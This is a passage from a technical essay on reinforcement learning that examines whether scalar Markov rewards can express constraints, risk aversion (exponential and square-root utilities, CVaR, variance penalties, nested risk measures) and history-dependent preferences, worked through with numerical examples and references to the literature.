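A defender of scalar reward can reply that anyone who has to choose makes trade-offs. Driving a taxi at 50 kilometres per hour instead of 30 trades safety for time, even if its designer never wrote down an exchange rate between them. The mathematics partly supports this. In a finite MDP, any policy that can't be improved on one aim without losing on another is optimal for some set of positive weights on the aims, though it may be tied with other policies. In Szepesvári's example, those weights are 1 and 1.

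But a single reward requires the same weights for all choices, and no pair of weights fits the taxi company's choices. Let a be the weight on earnings and b the weight on battery charge. Preferring Park to Drive implies 0 > 2a − b, so b > 2a. Preferring the mixture of Drive and Charge to the mixture of Park and Charge implies a > ½b, so b < 2a. The company trades earnings against battery charge at a different rate in each choice.

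The defender might then say that the company doesn't really want a strict limit. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, trains language models to maximise one objective while keeping others above adjustable thresholds. A developer who lowers the harmlessness threshold after seeing how much it reduces helpfulness is trading one aim against the other, and a weighted sum may describe that goal better than a threshold does. This reply doesn't work for a company that would refuse to exceed a legal limit on its average emissions however much it stood to gain.

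Szepesvári distinguishes two readings of Sutton's hypothesis. One is advice to researchers to concentrate on problems with a single objective because they will make the fastest progress that way. The other is the claim that one reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. Constrained MDPs count against the claim, but a researcher could accept this and still follow the advice.

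## Risk aversion as a curved utility of the return

A designer with a single objective may still reject the policy with the highest expected return. In the Safe and Risky problem, a cautious person might prefer Safe's certain return of 2 to Risky's expected return of 2.5. Whether the agent should be equally cautious depends on what the returns of 2, 5 and 0 stand for.

### Where the attitude to risk belongs

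Skalse and Abate point out that most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a coin toss for $2,000,000, although the toss is worth $1,000,000 on average. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that this is because an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, such a person's utility is a concave function of money, meaning that its graph flattens as the amount grows.

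This person is averse to risk in money but neutral to risk in utility, because they rank gambles by expected utility and ignore how widely the utility varies. The utility scale already reflects their aversion to risk in money, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern method derives the scale from their choices between gambles.

Reinforcement learning treats the return as utility. If a designer found the values 2, 5 and 0 by comparing gambles, then expected return is the right measure and Risky is the better policy. Making the agent cautious about these returns would count the designer's caution twice. But if the returns are euros or points in a game, expected return does not account for that caution, and the designer should rank policies by the expected value of U(G), where U is a curved function. If U is the square root, Safe is better, because it is worth √2 ≈ 1.41 and Risky is worth ½√5 ≈ 1.12.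 This designer considers getting *a* for certain as good as a 63% chance of *b*, compared with a 40% chance under expected return.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the certain amount that is as good as the gamble. Under the square-root utility, Risky's certainty equivalent is 1.12² ≈ 1.25. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −U''/U', measures how strongly U bends, and therefore how cautious the person is, at a given return.

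| Utility | Formula | Arrow–Pratt coefficient | Certainty equivalent of Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−G/2) | 1/2, constant | 1.23 |
| Square root | √G | 1/(2G), falls as G grows | 1.25 |
| Logarithm | ln G | 1/G, falls as G grows | 0 |
| Quadratic | G − G²/10 | 1/(5 − G), rises as G grows | 1.46 |

All four favour Safe. The logarithm makes Risky as bad as a certain return of 0, because ln G falls without limit as G approaches 0.

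Because U(G) is just another utility function on trajectories, this kind of risk aversion satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, unlike a constraint or a max-min rule. The difficulty is in splitting U(G) into rewards for single steps.

### Looking for a reward that gives the curved return

In the Safe and Risky problem, where each trajectory ends with a different move, rewards of 2√2, 2√5 and 0 for leaving a, b and c give the required returns of √2, √5 and 0.

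This stops working when different histories lead to the same state. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 or 0 on each of two steps and gets none afterwards, and its state before the second step is the same whatever the first reward was. With a discount factor of 1/2, the square root of the return is as follows.

| | Nothing on the second step | 1 on the second step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
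| Nothing on the first step | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 on the first step | 1 | 1.22 | 0.22 |

Under a Markov reward with a fixed discount, the second step adds the same amount to the return whatever happened on the first, so no such reward can produce both increases. The same comparison rules out every strictly concave function, whatever the discount factor. It also rules out any other reward that would rank all lotteries the same way, because its returns could differ from the square root only in their unit and zero point.

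Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion from their theorem about rankings of all sequences. If γ is at least 0.5 and the original reward isn't trivial, no Markov reward has a return equal, on every sequence, to any of these functions of the original return G:

- −e^(αG), for any α other than 0;
- G^(1−α), for any positive α other than 1;
- ln G;
- G − αG², for positive α, if no return exceeds 1/(2α).

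The lower limit on γ comes from the theorem, which assumes only that the two rankings agree. The two-step comparison doesn't need this limit, so it makes no difference for these four functions. But the condition that every sequence is possible matters, as the new rewards for Safe and Risky show.

The problem also affects how the agent should act. Suppose someone with a square-root utility and no discounting must choose between a certain 2 and a coin toss for 5 or nothing. If they start from 0, the certain 2 has a utility of √2 ≈ 1.41 and the toss has an expected utility of ½√5 ≈ 1.12, so they prefer the certain 2. If they have already earned 10, the certain 2 gives √12 ≈ 3.46 and the toss gives ½√15 + ½√10 ≈ 3.52, so they prefer the toss. This violates memorylessness, because adding the same past to both futures reverses their ranking. An agent that responds only to its current state can't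 follow both preferences if the state doesn't record its earnings.

### Exponential utility without a discount

One kind of curved utility does have a Markov reward if the discount can vary from transition to transition. Let G be the undiscounted sum of rewards and let

U = 1 − e^(−αG), with α > 0.

Now put a transition t, with reward r, before a history h. The total becomes r + G(h), so

U(t·h) = 1 − e^(−αr) e^(−αG(h)).

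Since e^(−αG(h)) is 1 − U(h), this gives

U(t·h) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) U(h).

This is the form r(t) + m(t)u(h) that *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* derives from memorylessness. The new reward, 1 − e^(−αr), and the multiplier, e^(−αr), depend only on the transition t. If r is never negative, the multiplier is at most 1, so the preference also satisfies temporal γ-indifference as Bowling and colleagues state it. A negative r makes the multiplier greater than 1, so the preference still satisfies memorylessness but not temporal γ-indifference.

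If rewards are never negative, we can treat each reward r as an independent raffle ticket that wins with probability 1 − e^(−αr). U is then the probability that at least one ticket wins. A later ticket matters only if all the earlier ones have lost, so a reward counts for less when it follows a large one.

Suppose there is no discounting, and leaving a, b and c gives rewards of 2, 5 and 0. With α = 0.5, the new rewards are 0.63, 0.92 and 0. Safe then has value 0.63 and Risky has value 0.46, so the agent takes Safe. With α = 0.1, Safe has value 0.18 and Risky has value 0.20, so the agent takes Risky. The choice changes at α ≈ 0.16.

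This doesn't contradict the result about −e^(αG), which concerns rewards with one fixed discount. If the two-step example has no discounting and α = 0.5, collecting 1 on the second step adds 0.39 to the utility if the agent collected nothing earlier and 0.24 if it collected 1. Multiplying a reward of 0.39 by 1 in the first case and by 0.61 in the second produces both increases. A fixed discount can't do this because it is the same in both cases.

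With this reward, earlier earnings multiply all later differences in utility by the same factor, so someone who refuses a gamble when poor also refuses it when rich. The utility also never exceeds 1, which limits the value of even an enormous prize. With α = 0.5, an even chance of a prize or nothing is never worth more than a guaranteed return of ln 2/0.5 ≈ 1.39, however large the prize. A person who becomes more willing to take risks as their winnings grow has a different utility function and can't use this construction.

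Howard and Matheson studied this objective in 1972. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, credit them with the first work on the subject and with the name "risk-sensitive Markov decision process". The certainty equivalent of a policy under exponential utility is

C = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αG)],

which for small α is approximately the mean return minus α/2 times its variance. For Risky with α = 0.1, both the formula and the approximation give 2.19. With α = 0.5, they give 1.23 and 0.94.

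The best certainty equivalent from each state satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

C(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) − (1/α) ln Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) e^(−αC(s')) }.

An agent can therefore plan backwards from the last step, as it does for expected return. Agents that don't know the transition probabilities can use Vivek Borkar's version of Q-learning for this objective.

### Why backward planning allows no other curve

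Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which measures of the return an agent can optimise exactly by planning backwards from the last step. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps and no discount. For each state, their method keeps the full probability distribution of the remaining return and chooses the action whose distribution scores best on the chosen measure. A measure can be optimised exactly if this always produces the best policy by that measure.

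They prove that a measure must meet two conditions to pass. The order of two distributions must not reverse when both are mixed with the same third distribution, or when the same constant is added to every return. If either condition fails, there is a two-step problem in which the method chooses wrongly. For example, suppose a measure ranks a certain 2 above a coin toss for 5 or 0, but reverses this order after a reward of 10. The method then plans the second step as if the first had given no reward.

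For measures that vary continuously with the distribution, the first condition leads to an expected utility E[f(G)], by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The second condition then determines the shape of f:

1. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of a coin toss between 0 and h.
2. Adding x to every outcome must preserve the indifference, so ½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)) for every x.
3. Differentiating once with respect to h and setting x = h = 0 gives φ'(0) = ½, if f'(0) isn't 0.
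4. Differentiating again and setting h = 0 gives ¼f''(x) = φ''(0)f'(x).
5. The solutions are straight lines if φ''(0) is 0, and otherwise exponentials.

The mean and exponential utility are therefore the only continuous measures that pass, apart from relabelled versions that rank returns the same way. The exponential appears in both results because the condition about adding a constant is memorylessness applied to past earnings.

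Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole distribution of returns instead of just the mean. The theorem implies that planning with this distribution in this way does not let the agent optimise any additional continuous measure exactly. Marthe and colleagues suggest that the method's practical successes have other causes, such as more stable learning.

### A fixed discount inside the return

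If the return is G(t·h) = r + γG(h), the derivation for exponential utility no longer works. The second exponential becomes e^(−αγG(h)), which is (1 − U(h))^γ, so

U(t·h) = 1 − e^(−αr) (1 − U(h))^γ.

The agent treats gambles after t as if its coefficient were αγ instead of α, so its utility for t followed by h isn't a reward plus a multiple of U(h). After n steps the coefficient is αγⁿ. A gamble with the same payoffs at the time it arises can therefore be unacceptable early on and attractive later. In discounted problems, only the mean passes the test of Marthe and colleagues, because the ranking must also stay the same when every return is multiplied by γ.

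Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with a 1976 example by Stratton Jaquette. Every second step, an agent returns to the same state and chooses between two gambles. The large gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the small gamble pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. With γ = 1/2, each round's payoffs count a quarter as much as the previous round's. The table gives certainty equivalents for α = 1, evaluated from the start.

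| | Mean payoff, first round | Certainty equivalent, first round | Certainty equivalent, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 2 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Small gamble | 1.4 | 1.10 | 0.32 |

The best plan is to take the small gamble in the first round and the large one in every later round, even though the agent is in the same state each time. A risk-neutral agent would take the large gamble from the start. An agent that restarted the calculation each round would always take the small gamble, contrary to its original plan.

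A designer can avoid this by applying the certainty equivalent one step at a time. The value of a state is then the reward plus γ times the certainty equivalent of the next state's value. Under mild technical conditions, this criterion always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In Jaquette's example, that policy takes the small gamble every time. Without discounting, the criterion agrees with exponential utility of the total reward.

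With a discount, however, the step-by-step criterion isn't an expected utility of the return. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent receives 8 or nothing after two steps, with γ = 1/2 and α = 1. The prospect is worth 0.34 if the coin is tossed on the first step and 0.17 if it is tossed on the second. In both cases the return is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so a designer who cares only about the return has no reason to treat them differently.

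### Keeping a record of past reward

Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder (2014) allow a general increasing utility function by adding two numbers to the state. One is the discounted reward so far, y, and the other is the discount that applies to the next reward, z. With the enlarged state, the best expected utility satisfies

V(s,y,z) = maxₐ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s', y + z·r(s,a), γz).

The agent starts with y = 0 and z = 1, and its utility depends on the final value of y. The person with the square-root utility can now refuse the coin toss at y = 0 and accept it at y = 10. An agent with exponential utility doesn't need y, because past earnings don't affect its choice, but it still needs z if rewards are discounted.

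The enlarged problem is harder to solve because y may take any value in a range. Marthe and colleagues note that such methods need much more computation in practice and don't conflict with their theorem, which applies to the problem with its original states. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the approach to agents that can't observe the state fully. It minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so a cautious agent has a convex function, which gives large costs disproportionate weight.

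### Other ways of discounting

People often seem more impatient about short delays than long ones, and a hyperbolic discount, such as a weight of 1/n for a reward on move n, describes this better than a fixed γ. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) combine such discount functions with risk aversion in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. Their agent tracks the time and its accumulated reward, and they prove that planning backwards gives an optimal policy when the number of steps is known and finite.

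In the first example, an agent on a grid can go to one of six targets, each with a different delay and gamble. The table gives the agent's best choice under exponential utility, where α = 0 means the agent is risk-neutral.

| α | Weight 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ on move n | Weight 1/n on move n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 or 0, on move 4 | 40 or 0, on move 2 |
| 0.5 | 40 or 10, on move 6 | 70 or 20, on move 10 |
| 1.5 | 20 for certain, on move 8 | 40 or 30, on move 12 |

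Each of the six combinations leads to a different target. Changing the discount function makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and both cautious agents choose a later one. The hyperbolic discount is steeper than the fixed one over the first few moves and flatter afterwards, so it favours either an early gamble or a long wait for a safer payoff. The targets that pay 70 or 0 and 40 or 0 become unattractive at α = 0.5 because neither can be worth more than 1.39.

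Moghimi and colleagues also simulate an investor who chooses among 15 portfolios and can pay for an early goal costing 100 or a late one costing 150. When there are 30 periods and the late goal is worth twice as much as the early one, a risk-neutral investor pays for the early goal much more often under hyperbolic discounting than under a fixed discount. The effect is smaller for risk-averse investors, who choose safer portfolios and tend to secure the early goal under either discount.

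Their largest experiment compares two agents with the same hyperbolic discount on 50 Atari games. One plans for how its discount will change over time, while the other acts at every step as if the game had just begun. The first agent scores higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It still outperforms a version of the second agent that also observes the time, so observing the time doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparison tests how agents handle time, so it gives little evidence about risk aversion.

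Over long periods, discounting removes the risk aversion. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for a smooth and strictly increasing utility, bounded rewards and discount weights with a finite sum, the agent's ranking of actions approaches the risk-neutral one. Late rewards change the total so little that the utility curve is almost straight over that range. For exponential utility, an agent that switches to a risk-neutral policy with a fixed discount after T steps loses at most

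αΔ²D²/8

in certainty equivalent, where Δ is the range of possible rewards and D is the sum of the discount weights from step T onward. With α = 1, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.18 for a switch after 20 steps and 0.0003 for a switch after 50.

This makes planning easier, but it may not be what a designer wants. A delivery robot with this objective would drive carefully at first, but an hour later it would take almost any gamble with a slightly higher mean return. To keep it equally cautious throughout, the designer could use exponential utility without a discount, or apply the certainty equivalent at each step and accept that the robot's preferences will also depend on when it learns the outcome.

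## Risk measures and other objectives that break independence

An agent that maximises the expected square root of its return is maximising an expected utility, so its preferences satisfy independence. Several popular risk measures are not the expectation of any utility function. They depend on the distribution of returns as a whole, so the best choice in one branch of a gamble can depend on what would have happened in another.

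### Penalising variance

One way to make an agent cautious is to rank policies by mean return minus λ times the variance. Bowling and colleagues describe a problem in which maximizing this objective requires memory. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the chances are equal and there is no discounting.

| Second reward | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
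|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Choosing the opposite beats always choosing 1 when 1 > 1.5 − λ/4, that is, when λ > 2. Randomising doesn't help, because the variance of a mixture is at least the average of the variances of its parts.

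If the state before the choice doesn't show the first reward, no Markov policy can choose its opposite. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and propose adding the missing information to the state. The axiom does fail. Suppose λ is 3 and t is a transition with a reward of 1. If A is a coin toss for 0 or 2 and B is a certain 1, the axiom holds only with γ(t) = 1. But if A is a certain 2 and B is a certain 0, γ(t) = 1 requires indifference between a toss for 3 or 0, which scores −5.25, and a toss for 1 or 2, which scores 0.75.

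Independence also fails, which is the more basic problem. At λ = 3, a guaranteed 2 scores 2 and a guaranteed 0 scores 0, but an even mixture of them scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is below both. An agent with this preference would refuse a free coin toss that pays 2 or nothing.

Memorylessness, by contrast, holds. A deterministic past reward raises every mean equally and leaves every variance unchanged, so it can't alter the ranking of futures. According to Bowling and colleagues' Theorem 6.1, memorylessness and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms together imply temporal γ-indifference, if γ(t) may exceed 1. Completeness, transitivity and continuity also hold, so independence must be the axiom that fails.

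If the state records the first reward, a designer can reward the agent for choosing the opposite, which makes that policy optimal. But no reward function, even one that depends on the whole history, can represent the preference itself, because the expected return of an even mixture is always halfway between those of its parts and so can't be below both.

The agent may also abandon its plan. After receiving a first reward of 1, it can end with either 1 or 2 for certain. If it applies the score again at that point, it chooses 2.

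### The worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst fraction α of cases. Banking regulators use it as a standard measure of risk. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α approaches 0. In the Safe and Risky problem, Risky returns 0 in the worst half of cases, so its CVaR at α = 1/2 is 0, compared with 2 for Safe. Risky has the higher CVaR only when α is above 5/6.

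CVaR never penalises an agent for a better outcome, but it also violates independence. The table gives the mean of the worst half of outcomes for two options, alone and in even mixtures.

| | Alone | Mixed with a certain 0 | Mixed with a certain 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| An even chance of 3 or 10 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 |

Mixing with 0 fills the worst half with zeros, so the options tie. Mixing with 100 reverses their order, because the worst half of the second mixture contains both the 3 and the 10. CVaR therefore violates even the consistency condition of Colaço Carr and colleagues, which allows mixing to create a tie but not to reverse a preference.

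Preferences must satisfy both independence and memorylessness to be represented by a Markov reward. CVaR satisfies only memorylessness, and the square-root utility only independence. CVaR is memoryless because, if an agent receives a reward r and then faces a lottery discounted by γ, the CVaR of the total is r plus γ times the CVaR of the lottery, so receiving r first doesn't change how CVaR ranks lotteries.

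### A running budget

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), reduced the CVaR problem to an ordinary MDP with a larger state space. They minimise costs, but the method works equally well for rewards. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

CVaR(G) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)] }.

Here z is a target, and max(z − G, 0) is the amount by which the return G falls short of it. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the expected value of this amount, which is equivalent to maximising an expected utility of the return and so satisfies independence. CVaR violates independence because the best target depends on the whole lottery.

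*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) describes the method as two nested problems. The outer problem searches for the best target z, and the inner problem is a standard MDP whose state also records a budget b, the amount the agent must still earn to reach the target. The budget starts at z and becomes (b − r)/γ after a reward r.

Suppose there is no discounting and the agent must choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 3 or 10. With a budget of 10, the expected shortfall is 6 for the certain 4 and 3.5 for the gamble, so the agent gambles. If it has already earned 6, the budget falls to 4 and the expected shortfalls are 0 and 0.5, so it takes the certain 4.

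Suppose a coin toss either pays 100 and ends the task, or leads to this choice with nothing earned so far. With α = 1/2 and a target of 4, the best plan takes the certain 4, and the formula gives 4. With a target of 10, the best plan gambles, and the formula gives 10 − 2 × ¼ × 7 = 6.5. No other target gives more, so gambling is the best plan overall. An agent that keeps its target has no reason to change this plan later, and Bäuerle and Ott give CVaR a time-consistent interpretation. An agent that recalculates its CVaR after missing the 100 would take the certain 4 instead.

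A similar method works for a variance penalty, because the variance is the smallest expected squared distance from any number c:

mean − λ × variance = max over c of E[G − λ(G − c)²].

CVaR and mean–variance both belong to a family called optimised certainty equivalents. Moghimi and colleagues handle this family by solving the inner problem for many starting budgets and then searching a grid for the best one. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use the same family to define "risk-sensitive".

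### A popular shortcut that fails

Because a budget can take any value, solving the inner problem requires a lot of computation. Many researchers therefore adopted a method that Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, in which the state includes a risk level between 0 and 1.

The method uses the fact that CVaR is the lowest expected return an imaginary adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of trajectories. The adversary may multiply each probability by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. After each step, the risk level gives the limit on how much more the adversary may increase the probabilities. For a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level, the method gives the correct CVaR.

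*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example to show that the method can miss the best policy however fine the grid of risk levels is, contrary to what researchers had believed. In the example, α is 1/2 and the agent starts in state x or y with equal probability. In y it receives 10. In x it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

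If the agent takes the certain 0, the mean of its worst half of cases is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the −50, with probability 0.2, and enough of the 10s to make up the remaining 0.3, so the mean is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

The error arises because the method lets the agent choose its action in x after seeing how likely the adversary has made x, when an agent actually has to commit first. Once the agent has committed, the adversary makes x certain if the agent chose the certain 0, and gives x a probability of 0.4 if it chose the gamble. Under the method's order, the adversary does best by setting the probability to 0.6, which gives a total of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. No real policy achieves this value. Both actions are worth 0 in x at that probability, so the method may select the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

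A finer grid doesn't fix the problem. The result refutes optimality claims in several papers and affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track accumulated reward, including Bäuerle and Ott's, are unaffected. Tracking risk levels also works for value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst fraction of outcomes.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, also give an example in which no single policy based on the state and the current risk level is optimal for every starting risk level. They advise developers to train a separate policy for each starting risk level they need.

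### Measuring risk once or at every step

The measures so far are static, because they apply once to the total return. A nested measure ρ applies at every step, as the step-by-step certainty equivalent does:

V(s) = maxₐ ρ[R(s,a,s') + γV(s')].

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that nested risk measures, like exponential utility, let an agent plan backwards on the original states. The value of each state already accounts for the best choices from there on, so the agent has no reason to change its plan later.

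A nested risk measure can give different values to policies with the same distribution of returns. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that the value can also depend on the order of the rewards, which makes it hard to interpret. Suppose a gamble gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 8 otherwise. If a single draw decides the result, the mean of the worst half is 4. If instead a first coin toss gives 8 on heads and leads to a second toss, for 0 or 8, on tails, the probabilities are the same but the nested value is 0. The worst half of the second toss is worth 0, so the worst half of the first toss is also worth 0.

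Caution also accumulates when a risk measure is nested. If ten coin tosses each pay 10 or nothing, the mean total over the worst half of cases is about 38. The nested measure values each toss at 0, so it values the whole series at 0. An agent that used it would prefer a certain payoff of 1 to the ten tosses.

| Objective | Same value for the same distribution of returns? | Does the agent keep to its plan? | What must the state record? |
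|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes | Nothing extra |
| CVaR of the return | Yes | Only if it keeps its original target | A budget |
| CVaR at every step | No | Yes | Nothing extra |

### When uncertainty resolves

In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory for people who care about when they learn an outcome, even if they can't act on the news. Someone waiting for a medical result that won't affect their treatment may want it today or may prefer another week without knowing. The probabilities of the final outcomes are the same in both cases.

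Kreps and Porteus apply independence only to lotteries that resolve at the same time. In the simplest version of their theory, the utility of an event t followed by an uncertain future L is

U(t·L) = W(t, E[U(L)]),

where W increases with the expected utility of the future. If the agent learns which future it will get before t happens, its utility is the average of W over the possible futures.

Suppose two futures are equally likely and have utilities of 0 and 100. If W is the square root of the expected utility, learning later which future will happen is worth √50 ≈ 7.1 and learning earlier is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so the agent prefers to wait. If W is the square of the expected utility divided by 100, learning later is worth 25 and learning earlier is worth 50, so the agent prefers to learn earlier. The agent is indifferent to the timing only if W is a straight line, r(t) + m(t)E[U(L)],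 which is the same formula that memorylessness gives, with a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t).

The discounted criterion that applies an exponential certainty equivalent at each step has a curved W, so it favours early news. Nested CVaR doesn't fit the theory because it violates independence within a single step. A designer with an ordinary reward function can still favour early news by giving the news's arrival its own reward.

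### Independence for chance but not for choice

An entropy bonus also breaks independence, because it makes an agent value a random choice above the average value of the actions. With a bonus weight β of 1, an agent choosing between Safe, Risky and Quit takes Risky 59% of the time, Safe 36% and Quit 5%. The average return is 2.20, but the bonus raises the value to 3.02. If a machine drew the action with the same probabilities, independence would give a value of 2.20.

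*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, which applies independence only to randomness from the environment, treats the difference as the value of being able to choose. Besides dynamic consistency, the theory makes these requirements of choices:

- The ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, and not on the other actions available.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if it could no longer take that action.
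- A better action is more probable than a worse one, and improving an action never makes the choice as a whole less valuable.

With at least three actions, these conditions hold exactly when the agent follows the exponential policy that an entropy bonus produces, and the value of the state is β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β). The exponential comes from the requirement on ratios. Let ψ(d) be the ratio for two actions whose values differ by d. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials.

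The requirement on lost value then determines the bonus. Losing an action that has probability p must reduce the agent's value by −β log(1 − p). Losing Quit would therefore reduce it by about 0.05, even though Quit is the worst of the three actions.

The paper acknowledges that the requirement on lost value is a strong assumption, and it doesn't explain why choice should be valuable in itself. The requirement on ratios is also doubtful when actions are similar. If a language model has eleven equally good responses and ten are paraphrases of each other, it gives one of those ten 91% of the time. The value formula also adds a bonus of β log 11 for these eleven responses, compared with β log 2 if each of the two distinct responses had only one wording. Grouping similar responses before choosing reduces the bias toward the response with more wordings, but the designer has to decide what counts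 as similar.

The paper proves that lowering β never reduces the agent's expected return when discounts are below 1, so an agent with a large bonus may give up reward to keep its choices varied.

### What caution costs

Moghimi and colleagues' grid of six targets also shows how much return an agent can lose by being cautious. The table uses a discount of 0.8 per step, and the CVaR row follows from the same payoffs.

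| Objective | Chosen target | Expected discounted return | Mean of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 70 or 0 | 17.92 | 0 |
| Exponential utility, α = 0.5 | 40 or 10 | 8.19 | 3.28 |
| Exponential utility, α = 1.5 | 20 for certain | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| CVaR over the worst half | 20 for certain | 4.19 | 4.19 |

The most cautious agents give up 77% of the expected return to raise the mean return in the worst half of outcomes from 0 to 4.19. The agent with the milder exponential utility gives up 54% and gets most of the same protection. These are exact calculations for one small grid, so they don't measure how reliably a learning agent would find such policies in a larger problem.

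### Risk-neutrality or tail measures

Godbout and Durand support tail measures such as CVaR with examples like surgery, where the shortest path to an organ may pass close to an artery. A policy with the best average return can still do terribly on some trajectories. But a risk-neutral agent will also avoid rare disasters if the penalty for them is large enough. Suppose the short path gives 1 unit more reward than the longer one but injures one patient in 1,000. A risk-neutral agent takes the longer path if the penalty for an injury is more than 1,000 units. An agent that maximises CVaR over the worst 5% of cases takes it if the penalty is more than 50, because it weights the injury twenty times as heavily.

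This extra weight disappears when injuries are common. Suppose two operations injure 6% and 60% of patients, and all injuries are equally bad. The worst 5% of cases are then all injuries for both operations, so CVaR at that level ranks them equally, whereas expected return always reflects the difference in injury rates.

CVaR is better justified when the designer doubts the probabilities. In the Safe and Risky problem, CVaR at α = 5/6 lets the adversary multiply probabilities by up to 1.2. The chance of ending in c can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers Risky's expected return to 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same as Safe's. A designer who thinks the model could be wrong by more than this has a reason to prefer Safe, even with the original rewards.

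Tail measures give much less protection against a wrong reward. If a designer mistakenly gives a harmful outcome a high reward, that outcome falls at the top of the distribution of returns, and CVaR doesn't treat it as a loss. A harmful action with a guaranteed high reward may even look especially safe. To guard against this, the designer would have to include the possible mistake in the model, for example by treating the true reward function as a random draw from several candidates.

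The best argument for risk-neutrality is that a designer who knows how bad each outcome is can put that judgement into the utility, where it has the same weight in every gamble. With CVaR, the weight of an injury depends on what else could happen to the patient. The usual arguments, that risk-neutrality makes planning simple and keeps the agent's choices consistent, are not decisive. A fixed target with a budget keeps a CVaR agent consistent, though it requires a larger state. A nested measure allows planning on the original states, though it may value the same distribution of returns differently.

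## Adding memory to the state so that a Markov reward exists

An agent that maximises CVaR can plan with a running budget in its state, and an agent with a square-root utility can plan with a record of its earnings. Both additions are forms of memory, and a designer who can add unlimited memory can make the whole history the state.

### The whole history as the state

As Bowling and colleagues point out, any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u over histories gives a history-dependent reward, the utility that a transition t adds to the history h:

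r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Along a history t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, these rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + … = u(t₁·…·tₙ) − u(ε).

The intermediate terms cancel, and u(ε) is the same for every history, so the expected total ranks lotteries as u does. The reward is also Markov, because the states before and after the transition are h and h·t.

The hiker wants a hot meal after the hard trail and a cold one after the easy trail. Suppose these two combinations have a utility of 3, the other two have a utility of 1, and either trail on its own has a utility of 0. A hot meal then has a reward of 3 after the hard trail and 1 after the easy one. If the agent has to use a fixed discount γ, the designer can divide each reward by γⁿ, where n is the number of earlier transitions. With γ = 0.9, this multiplies a reward that comes after 100 transitions by about 38,000.

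Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that using the full history as the state makes the reward hypothesis trivially true. The memorylessness axiom restricts preferences only when different pasts can lead to the same state. Here each state has exactly one past, so the axiom rules out no preferences. The hypothesis then reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with utility split into per-step rewards. The designer also has to know the utility of every history before writing down the rewards, so the rewards add nothing to the description of the goal.

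Using the full history as the state makes the number of states very large. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are about 10¹⁶ histories of length 10. An agent never returns to an earlier state within an episode, and it may never see the same long history again. What it learns about opening a door after one history doesn't apply to any other history, unless the learning algorithm treats the two histories as similar. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the full history.

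### One remembered bit

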